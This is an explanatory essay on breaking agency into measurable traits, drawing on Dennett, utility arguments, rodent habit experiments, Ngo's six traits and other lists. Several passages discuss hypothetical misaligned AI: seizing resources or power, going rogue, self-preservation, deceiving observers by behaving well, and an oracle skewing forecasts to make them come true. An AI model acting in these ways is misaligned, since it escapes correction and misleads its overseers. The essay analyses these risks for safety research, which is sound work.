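# How agency is broken into traits and measured in machines, animals and simple devices

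## What does it mean to call something an agent?

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists apply the word mostly to people and animals, but also to companies, robots and computer programs, and they disagree about where it stops applying. Many researchers now treat agency as a set of traits that a system can have to different degrees, instead of looking for that boundary. They argue about which traits belong in the set and how to measure them.

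A falling stone, a thermostat and a rat looking for food respond differently when their surroundings change. The stone lands on the floor only because the floor is in its way, and if there is a table underneath, it stops on the table. When an open window cools a room in winter, a thermostat switches the boiler on and the room returns to the temperature on the dial. But this is the thermostat's only response, and if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps closing the same switch to no effect. A rat that finds its usual path blocked tries another. It also stops looking once it has eaten enough, so its behaviour depends on how much it currently values the food as well as on where the food is.

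Similar movements can have different causes. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a spot on a reef to anchor, with a grain of sand that the current tosses about. The two may follow similar paths, but the larva uses what it senses and its own energy to get where it does.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

Philosophers usually start from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes a standard theory that grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. On this theory, a person acts when the right mental states cause a movement in the right way. These states make the movement reasonable from the person's own point of view, and are typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, someone wants light, believes that the switch will provide it, and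 flips the switch. If the light also alerts a burglar, the person has alerted the burglar too, but unintentionally. Many philosophers now add intentions to the theory, because long-term planning seems to need commitments that beliefs and desires alone do not supply.

The theory depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to escape the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slips. His mental states have caused the movement he intended, yet the slip is not something he did. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it has been the theory's most persistent problem.

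A different difficulty matters more when comparing people with rats and software. The theory explains action by mental representations, states with a content such as "this switch turns on the light", and it is unclear which systems have them. Davidson thought that only creatures with language do. Other philosophers ascribe beliefs to animals whenever that best explains their behaviour, and some biologically minded theorists attribute a minimal agency to bacteria without ascribing any representations to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a more modest reading, in which the theory covers only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. That is probably the best way to keep the theory, but it makes the theory little help with most of the hard cases.

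### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts from prediction instead, and describes several strategies for working out what a thing will do next. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs.

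The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, on most mammals most of the time, and on chess computers to some extent. Dennett concluded that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in abundance.

An obvious worry about the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett's own example was the lectern in the lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. But the prediction is useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is useful with a chess computer because it cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones, and most observers could not narrow the list any other way.

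That reply is open to another objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick. Martians who were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps human beliefs exist only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. A Martian who tracks only particles does not see that these are interchangeable. Observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but Dennett wrote that how well it works is a "perfectly objective" matter.

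The answer to Nozick is strong, but the stance has a practical weakness: the observer must attribute the desires a system *ought* to have. For people, Dennett could start from a familiar list that includes survival, food and comfort. Nobody has such a list for a new kind of machine, and the machine's goals may be what the observer wants to find out. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* still takes a useful lesson from Dennett. It suggests asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents".

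### Why almost anything maximises utility

Economists and AI researchers often prefer a mathematical account. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes a system prefers more strongly. Where the result of an action *a* is uncertain, its expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

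An expected-utility maximiser picks the action for which this sum is highest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Breaking the axioms can lose a person money. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and be willing to pay a cent for each swap to a preferred drink. Starting with tea, this person would pay for juice, then coffee, then tea, and end up with the original drink and three cents less.

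It is tempting to conclude that any sufficiently competent system will avoid such losses, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, attacked the last step. The argument needs the notion of a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that fixes which action a system takes in each situation. Take any policy without randomness, and let *h* stand for everything that has happened so far. Now define

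$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, and nothing can earn more. So it maximises utility, whatever it does.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, one heater switches on when its sensor reads "cold" and off when it reads "warm", while another has crossed wires and does the reverse. Both receive the readings cold, warm, cold. If a utility function gives one point each time a heater does what the first heater's policy would do, the first heater scores 3 and the second scores 0. A function built the same way from the second heater's policy swaps the scores, so each heater perfectly maximises one of the two functions. Even a heater that flips a coin maximises a function that gives every outcome the same number, because all behaviour is then equally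 good. Saying that something maximises utility therefore excludes nothing until somebody restricts the function, for instance by letting it depend only on the room's temperature an hour from now. Formal measures of goal-directedness depend on such restrictions.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that a system can be incoherent by its own standards even if some set of preferences would fit everything it does. She imagines a shopping assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing to use the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. If the assistant is actually driven by a liking for gym access and for money, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is failing by its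 own standards, even though an outsider can always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Either the assistant or its makers then have a reason to fix it.

Grace grants that this pressure may be weak and may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences inside. Within those limits the objection succeeds, because it relies on the internal workings that produce the behaviour, which Shah's construction leaves out.

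### Looking inside

The intentional stance and the expected-utility account are behavioural, because whether they fit a system depends on what it does across situations. Whether a cognitive definition fits depends on the process that produces the behaviour. The best-known cognitive definition in AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A route planner that compares candidate routes by travel time fits this definition. However well a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, it is not an optimiser, because the search was done earlier by the person who designed it and the cap itself runs none.

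The definition avoids the triviality problem because it excludes crossed wires and bottle caps. But nobody is sure what would make an objective "explicit" in a brain, or in a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The definition also counts the learning algorithms that train neural networks as agents, because they search through possible settings of those numbers, though few people would call them agents. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push coherently toward one outcome.

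The bottle cap also illustrates the difference between a design objective and a goal of the system's own, which people often confuse. A design objective is what a designer, a training process or natural selection shaped a system to do well at. A system can have one without the other. Natural selection shaped plants to reproduce, but plants only carry out responses that selection has already filtered. Humans do plan, and they plan for things other than spreading their genes, which is why some decide not to have children.

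A trained machine can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues describe an artificial agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that has learned to reach doors and one that has learned to reach red things will score identically, however many of these mazes they are trained on. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the first will go to the door and the second to the red object.

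### Goals and habits

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in animals. When a rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may do so because it expects food and wants it. This is goal-directed control, in which the animal selects actions by representing their outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are now. Or the rat may press because pressing has produced food so often in this box that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it. This is habitual control, which relies on values learned for the actions themselves, without representing the outcome.

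The standard way to distinguish goal-directed action from habit is to make the reward less valuable. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual design, in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats one of the foods until it is full. If the animal is acting on its goals, it should promptly do less of whatever produced that food, but if it is acting out of habit, it should carry on as before.

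Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 27 mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They taught the mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last phase of training, which lasted two days for some mice and seven for the others, pressing produced a drink only at varying intervals of around 30 seconds. Before the test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes, with the flavour it had worked for on one day and the other flavour on another. It then had ten minutes with the lever but no rewards, so that it could not learn during the test that pressing had become less worthwhile. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days.

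In a further test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and lost rewards as a result.

The measures so far are behavioural, meaning they use only what the animals did in situations the experimenters chose. Manusky and colleagues added a mechanistic measure, which concerns a system's internal states. They gave some mice a genetically engineered receptor that allowed the researchers to quiet cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habit. When they quieted those cells, overtrained mice again adjusted to both changes. Together, the two kinds of measure give better evidence than either alone, because the behaviour shows what the habit consists of and the intervention shows that this region helps sustain it.

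The behavioural half needs some caution. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) point out that when an animal keeps responding for a reward that has lost its value, this counts against goal-directed control but doesn't establish a habit. Establishing a habit also requires showing that a particular stimulus controls a particular response. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with both responses earning the same food. When the food lost its value, the rats kept responding and still matched each response to its signal.

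### The same ideas in machines

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). By convention, the field calls such a program an "agent" whether its learning is "model-free" or "model-based". A model-free program stores an average payoff for each action and favours the actions with the best record, which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* equates with habit. This takes little computation, but when the environment changes, the program has to experience the new consequences before its stored values become accurate. A model-based program learns how the environment works and computes the value of its options from that. It can adapt at once, but it needs far more computation.

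A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Developers build a language-model agent by surrounding the model with software that gives it a memory, tools such as a web browser, and repeated turns. In each turn, the model writes a command, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to write its next command.

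People use the word "agent" loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares definitions from the AI company Anthropic and the software firm LangChain. Under Anthropic's definition, the model directs its own process and use of tools, while LangChain's requires only that a model decide the control flow of an application. A program in which a model picks between two menu options would satisfy LangChain's definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition is broader still. It covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which arguably includes a thermostat.

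Researchers can also take mechanistic measures of neural networks, often with a probe. They record the numbers a network computes internally while it handles many inputs, then train a much simpler model, the probe, to predict some fact from them, such as the agent's position in a maze or the move it will make several steps later. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the internal numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the behaviour changes, much as the mouse experimenters did when they quieted the striatum.

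### Why break agency into traits?

A briefly trained mouse and an overtrained one are both agents by any ordinary standard, but knowing this doesn't help predict which will stop pressing for a drink that has lost its appeal. Chai and Railton propose thinking of each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. This gives each agent an agency profile, which has a separate score for each trait and no single total.

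Profiles matter for risk because different traits bring different dangers. A driverless taxi gets its end goal from the passenger, who chooses the destination, but it makes split-second decisions that no human has time to check. A regulator who asked only whether the car had goals of its own would miss the risk from its independence in choosing means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue more generally that rules that ignore degrees of autonomy will hold back harmless systems or leave dangerous ones without enough oversight.

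Moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake, may also depend on particular traits. Many people think a being must be conscious for its interests to count, and *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* treats the difference between habit and goal-directed behaviour as important to the debate over which animals and machines are conscious. If both views are right, whether a system represents the consequences of its actions bears on how we should treat it. Its success alone may not, since an overtrained mouse acting from habit gets its drink as reliably as any other mouse until the rules change.

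## Which six traits did Richard Ngo propose?

One widely read list of traits comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), a report about whether advanced AI could take control of humanity's future. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ngo defended a four-step argument that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, that the goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will end up in control.

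In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo was least confident in the step about agents, judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Resources and continued existence help with a great many goals, but he pointed out that we can expect a capable AI to seek them only if its goals are large enough for them to help, and only if it notices that they help and pursues them to extremes. For example, a program whose goal is to win the current game of chess would gain little from acquiring a power station. Ngo also conceded that his arguments about AI goals might rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, though he doubted that anyone could reason about general intelligence without some.

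### Why not use an existing account?

Ngo was dissatisfied with expected utility, the intentional stance and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. He objected, as Shah had, that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. He argued that the intentional stance works only for an observer who already knows roughly what the system's goals are.

He also objected to both on the grounds that a system can try to do something and do it badly. A chess beginner who leaves the queen undefended may have wanted to lose it, believed it was safe, or got tired of calculating, and the move alone doesn't show which. He concluded that to work out the goals of systems with limited reasoning, researchers have to examine how the systems think as well as what they do.

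Hubinger and colleagues did address the thinking in their definition, which Ngo called a promising start. But he too was unsure what counts as "explicit" in a brain, and he disliked that the definition also covers gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. In his own list, he tried to be more specific about the kind of thinking involved.

In the comments on the report, one reader defended the intentional stance, arguing that goals have a special structure because they can be described briefly, so there are not that many candidates to choose from. This is a fair answer to the charge that the stance is useless on neural networks, but the reader admitted that it gives no way to compute how goal-directed a system is.

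### The six traits

Ngo's traits are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

Ngo used *self-awareness* to mean what is called self-modelling here, not consciousness. A self-aware system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AI that learned only from third-person descriptions might lack this understanding. It could build a highly sophisticated model of the world that left out itself and its outputs, as he suggested an advanced language model or physics model might. One reader replied that experience of acting would tend to teach a system this. A robot's body is present in every scene it learns from and is relevant to most of its predictions, so modelling its body is useful. Modelling itself is useful in the same way to a program that sees the results of its own outputs.

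*Planning* means considering a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. Highly intelligent systems will be able to plan but may not always do so, and developers might deliberately train a system to consider only short or restricted plans. A reader objected that a system with few options could still pursue a goal. Ngo agreed, but he thought the restriction would make the system less goal-directed. He said people are less goal-directed when they only do things they have seen other people do.

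Ngo used *consequentialism* to mean choosing among plans mainly by the value of their outcomes, whereas in ethics the word names a theory about what makes actions right. People have this trait only in part, because they often obey rules regardless of the outcome, as when someone refuses to tell a lie that would do some good.

One reader thought that this understated how far people are from being consequentialists, since they also act from habit, instinct and imitation. The overtrained mice that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer wanted support that point. Another reader argued that following a rule can itself be consequentialist, because people may do it when calculating the consequences each time works out worse. Both are probably right, so watching someone follow a rule reveals little about how consequentialist they are until the rule starts to produce bad results.

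*Scale* is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Ngo noted that AIs always train in small-scale environments, so they would have to generalise to acquire large-scale goals. When a reader asked what "sensitive" meant, he answered that an agent is sensitive if differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes even sometimes change what it does now. The reader pointed out that this covers everything from a system that considers such outcomes once to one that considers little else.

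A system has *coherence* if it is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best. People lack coherence when their quick impulses conflict with their considered aims, or when their goals change a lot over the years. Evolution may have caused such conflicts in people, but Ngo didn't rule out that an AI could develop separate modules with similar problems. He found coherence the most natural trait to apply to groups, whose members can share goals to varying degrees. When a reader doubted that an agent must keep one goal forever, Ngo agreed but said it does need to keep one "for more than a few minutes".

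*Flexibility* means adapting plans as circumstances change. An agent without it repeats a fixed routine and is called "sphexish", after a digger wasp that is said to inspect its burrow again each time an experimenter moves its prey away from the entrance. Ngo expected inflexible agents to arise where one initial plan is usually enough, or where planning takes time away from acting. They could also arise in teams, where many AIs help draw up a plan and any one of them may be able to carry it out but not rethink it well.

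### Degrees, and a possible circularity

Each trait comes in degrees. A system can compare three plans or three million, and it can base all of its choices on outcomes or only a few. It can also be high on one trait and low on another, so there are many ways to be less than fully agentic. Ngo thought that a calculator probably has none of the traits, that navigation software has consequentialism to a limited extent, and that most animals have several traits to various degrees. He proposed no units or tests, so these placements are informed guesses. He called the list a good starting point but didn't claim that it was precise or complete. In the comments, he said that a system should count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits.

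The most probing objection in the comments was that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together reintroduce the optimiser without naming it. A system that sees itself as part of the world, considers many plans and picks the one with the best outcomes is still searching for whatever scores highest by some objective. As with Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is unclear what that objective is and where in the system it sits. Ngo replied that his version requires a system to represent the values of its choices, not the whole function that produces those values, but he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The commenter preferred the older definition in one respect, because the puzzle about explicit objectives is easier to see there than in the list of traits.

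The objection is a serious one, but it doesn't apply to scale, coherence or flexibility. Gradient descent searches for settings that score well without taking into account effects decades away. Ngo's list, unlike the older definition, can be used to distinguish it from a system that does consider those effects.

Another critic complained that the list describes how goal-directedness arises more than what it leads a system to do, which makes it less useful for prediction than Dennett's stance. Ngo answered that how it arises was more important to know, because nobody had an AGI to observe and any forecast had to start from how people would train one. He added that a system might behave well only to deceive its observers, and that if developers built something dangerously goal-directed, they would need to know which part of the training to change. The critic accepted that training matters but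 wanted to start with a definition that researchers could check in a finished system. The list doesn't fully meet either demand, though the two are compatible.

### Ten coffees

A long exchange in the comments began with a thought experiment in which an AI converts the solar system into computing machinery to achieve its final goal. That goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is true. The goal looks modest, so a reader asked why Ngo thought that only large-scale goals lead an agent to pursue power.

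He replied that the story skips the most important part, which is what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a mathematics problem, and during training it can only think about the problems and never has a chance to seize resources. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means possible or the goal of solving them by thinking, since the rewards fit both equally well.

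His other example was someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone does it. Some people want to save money, but even those who don't care about the money usually think of the task as getting a coffee, not as maximizing the chance of getting one. Ngo saw no reason why an AI could not treat all its goals the way these people treat getting a coffee. He conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad name for this trait, because the trait depends on how the agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself.

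Another reader would have described the same contrast as a difference in agency. One system tries to prove the hypothesis by thinking, and another first seizes power to build a supercomputer. They may share a goal, but the second considers more varied and ambitious plans. If so, scale is partly a product of planning, because an agent that never thinks of ordering ten coffees can't be influenced by what ten coffees would achieve.

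### A capable system with little agency

Ngo thought a question-answering system could work without planning or without consequentialism. For example, a regulator might ask such a system whether a certain bank will fail this year, and the system might forecast failures better than any human analyst.

Consequentialism could change the system's prediction about whether the bank will fail. If the system predicts failure and the news gets out, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A system that chose its answers by their outcomes, with the goal of making its forecasts come true, would therefore have a reason to predict failure even for a healthy bank. A system that lacks consequentialism gives the answer its evidence best supports, without comparing the outcomes of each possible answer.

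It could lack self-awareness too. Its model might include depositors, regulators and interest rates but leave out how depositors will react to its own forecast. This would make it somewhat less accurate in the few cases where the forecast affects the result. Its planning could be limited to a fixed kind of sequence, such as estimating the bank's losses, then its reserves, then comparing them.

Scale would stay low even if the regulator asked about the next fifty years, because the system would not choose its answer based on how it might affect the world over that time. Coherence could be high within a single forecast, with every step working toward the same answer, but nothing would connect one forecast to the next. The system could be fairly flexible, switching to another method when some of the bank's figures were missing. It would score close to zero on several traits of agency despite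 knowing more about banks than anyone.

An oracle, as such systems are often called, could have the ability to plan for others yet lack Ngo's planning trait, which concerns how a system selects its own behaviour. One reader doubted that an oracle could do without planning, since the regulator might ask it how to rescue the bank over five years. A good answer would require the oracle to construct and compare plans, but those plans would be the content of its answer. It could work them out while its own behaviour consisted of solving one subproblem after another.

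This may not be much of a safeguard in practice. The same reader imagined a mediocre trading program that asks a superintelligent oracle how to make the most profit, then follows the advice. Together they have the oracle's knowledge and the trader's goals. Ngo's framework allows for this, because he did not think all the traits had to be in one neural network, and he thought a group of specialised systems could be much more agentic than any of its members.

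### Does agency come with intelligence?

Ngo's underlying claim was that agency is a set of capabilities a system has to develop in training, and that it "won't arise without selection for it". Training selects for a trait when the trait improves the system's score, so the adjustments that produce it persist.

Ngo noted that the best language models of 2020 could already answer a wide range of questions. He could imagine them improving until they answered questions no human knew the answer to, still without having any of the six traits. He gave the human visual system as a possible parallel, because it does very useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

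He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers do long division easily, for example, but walking across a cluttered room has been much harder for robots than for toddlers. Having goals and desires feels effortless to people, perhaps because evolution worked on it for so long. So an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one that wants things. On this view, understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us only because evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to act.

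Shah's essay, later retitled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI. One is that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, and the other is that people are particularly likely to build AI that way. Ngo's claim counts against the first reason but leaves open what people will build.

He then gave the opposing arguments. Humans became generally intelligent because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended environment, and AI developers may have to recreate those conditions, perhaps by training agents in complex simulated worlds. Agents that think strategically over long periods will usually do better there, so training will favour agency. Competition between agents should strengthen the effect, although he cautioned that the results are hard to predict, since interaction among humans also led to altruism.

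Economic pressure also favours more agentic AI. The broader a task is, the more it helps if the AI can find methods it wasn't trained to use. For example, an AI that aimed to improve its users' understanding could serve them far better than one that merely answers questions accurately. Ngo therefore expected that if several training methods could produce AGI, researchers would favour those that produce the most agentic systems. An AI that could modify itself would also have an incentive to become more agentic, because greater agency would help it achieve whatever goals it had. He thought most safety researchers would prefer to build less agentic systems first and use them to help align later, more agentic ones.

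These arguments are compatible with the claim that agency needs selection, since they are about where the selection would come from. To refute the claim, someone would have to find agency in a system whose training had never favoured it, even indirectly. One reader largely agreed with the claim, but cautioned that high intelligence is unlikely to develop without agentic traits because agentic learners seem to become intelligent more efficiently. On that view, a superintelligence without agency is possible, but people will probably build an agentic one first. It is still unknown which kind of training works fastest, and analysing the concept of agency won't answer that question.

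### Language models since 2020

Language models have since answered questions to which no human knew the answer, including open problems in mathematics, so that part of Ngo's expectation has come true. It is much harder to say whether they could have done so without any of the six traits. Ngo was imagining models that learned by predicting text and copying examples. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks, a kind of training he expected to favour agency. So if today's models turn out to plan or pursue goals, that won't show that intelligence automatically brings agency.

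Ngo's forecast about economic pressure has held up well, as companies now build language models into agents and sell them. He was less accurate about the training setting. His central example of training for general intelligence was a simulated three-dimensional world, and he mentioned extended conversations only as an alternative, but language turned out to be the main route.

Ngo suggested that a language model might not include itself in its model of the world. That suggestion needs more care now, because current chatbots readily describe themselves as AI systems and list their own limitations. But developers train them to give such descriptions, so the descriptions alone are weak evidence of self-modelling. Scale may be the hardest trait to check, because a system planning for the next century and one planning for the next hour could behave identically for most of that hour.

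## What other lists of traits exist, and where do they disagree?

Ngo chose his six traits with AI takeover in mind. Other researchers made different lists to distinguish living agents from inert matter, to foresee the harm software could do, or to compare animals with machines. Some differences only reflect these purposes, but a few are disagreements about what an agent is.

### Bacteria, kittens and tremors

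In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) criticized definitions of agents in cognitive science and robotics for using words such as "goal" and "action" without explaining them, which left unclear whether a particular robot or cell was an agent. They proposed that an agent must meet three conditions. It must set itself apart from its surroundings (individuality), be the active source of its interactions with them (asymmetry), and regulate this activity by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet (normativity).

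They tested the conditions on several cases. A gas in a container fails the first because only the container holds it together. A cell builds its own membrane, but when water seeps through by osmosis, the cell isn't doing anything. A person with Parkinson's disease produces a tremor with their own muscles, but the tremor serves no norm of theirs. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions because it builds its own body, drives its own movement, and moves in a way that helps keep it alive.

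Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on requiring only that an agent repeatedly change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. A person diving off a cliff does this by jumping, even if gravity causes the rest of the motion. The definition doesn't require the agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird still acts while the wind carries it. Nor does it require the agent to have more statistical influence on events, because after the first split second a diver moves almost exactly like someone falling.

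Barandiaran and colleagues traced norms to the fact that a living thing has to keep working in order to exist. A bacterium that finds no food has failed by a standard that its own survival sets, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity. A robot usually gets its standards from its designer, and people count its parts as one thing partly because that is useful to them. Still, Barandiaran and colleagues did not require an agent to be alive. Any network of processes that keep one another going could qualify, perhaps even a network of social habits. Tomczyk relies on this in *I Act Therefore I Live?* when she argues that the approach can cover groups and combinations of people and machines.

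### Lists made to predict harm

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their software does. They named four features that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
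- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user no longer decides which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguished agency from autonomy in the sense of running for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots do that, but they affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues denied that they have agency. They also insisted that the people who make software remain just as responsible for it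 when it is called agentic, as an employer can be liable for hiring carelessly. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts the same four features as sources of new risk. For example, a person usually has to run the malicious code a chatbot writes, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter list because its aim is to find which traits to remove from AI. It names three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and almost no choice about what to output. It would estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

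One definition of goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another when nothing else favours it. An image classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its makers arbitrarily count one category twice as heavily as another. A system with such a preference must also store it to keep pursuing the same outcome.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what has to be true of an AI before it would seek power against its makers' wishes. He listed four prerequisites concerning agency. The AI must be able to make and compare plans, those plans must drive its behaviour, it must be coherent enough to carry a plan through, and it must consider plans that involve going rogue. Two more prerequisites concern motivation. The AI must care about outcomes, and it must care about them over a long enough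 period for power to be worth acquiring. Ngo instead counted both as agency, under consequentialism and scale.

Carlsmith then added incentives. He imagined an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. She could have every agentic trait on every list and still choose not to try, depending on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

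### A list drawn from cause and effect

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues base their list of traits on causal diagrams in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series from the Causal Incentives Working Group. In their example, Mr Jones can turn his lawn sprinkler on or leave it off. He has *degrees of freedom* because he has more than one option, and *influence* because his choice affects how green the grass is.

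MacDermott and colleagues treat *adaptation* as the most important item. Suppose someone replaces Mr Jones's lawn with grass that needs less water. If he then waters less, this suggests that he was watering for the sake of the grass. A sprinkler on a timer would keep watering the same amount. They divide adaptation into four aspects: how quickly an agent adjusts, how well it performs after the change, how many kinds of change in its surroundings it can handle (robustness), and how many changes of goal it can handle (retargetability).

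They measured *coherence* by how similar the goal is from one decision to the next, and included *self-preservation* because an agent that stops existing can't pursue anything. They also suggested adding perception and separation from the environment. A cell is separated by its wall, and a company might separate itself by encrypting its internal emails. The advantage of this approach is that an experimenter can try to measure each trait by changing one thing and watching another, because each trait is the strength or quality of some causal relationship.

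### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) combined features from Chan and colleagues with older philosophical ideas. He wanted an account that could compare animals with AI systems and inform debates about AI risk and moral status. His dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A system has minimal *goal-directedness* if attributing goals to it helps predict its behavior. Dung took this test from Dennett, and even bacteria pass it. High goal-directedness requires goal-directed control, which the overtrained mice had lost. A system has minimal *autonomy* if it starts its own activity, as animals do but a chatbot waiting for a prompt does not. High autonomy also requires learning about the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone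 else's help.

*Planning* begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value something has as a step toward something else. The further ahead a system can plan, the more of this trait it has. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. Dung proposed that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. He was confident only that humans qualify, but thought intelligent animals might too.

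Dung also gave a rule for the claim that one system has more agency than another. Writing $x_i(A)$ for system A's score on dimension $i$, A has more agency than B if

$$x_i(A) \ge x_i(B) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad x_i(A) > x_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

This is a dominance rule, and it leaves many pairs unranked. If scores on the five dimensions were independent and never tied, A would beat B on all five with probability 1/32, and B would beat A with the same probability, so the rule would rank only one random pair in sixteen. Real traits tend to go together, so the rule should rank more pairs in practice, but it can't rank all systems.

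The table compares these lists with Ngo's. The matches are approximate because authors often define the same word differently or use different words for nearly the same thing.

| *AGI safety from first principles* | Barandiaran and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Dung | Bengio and colleagues | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | – | – | – | Intentionality (in part) | Situational awareness (a product of all three pillars) | Considering rogue plans (in part) |
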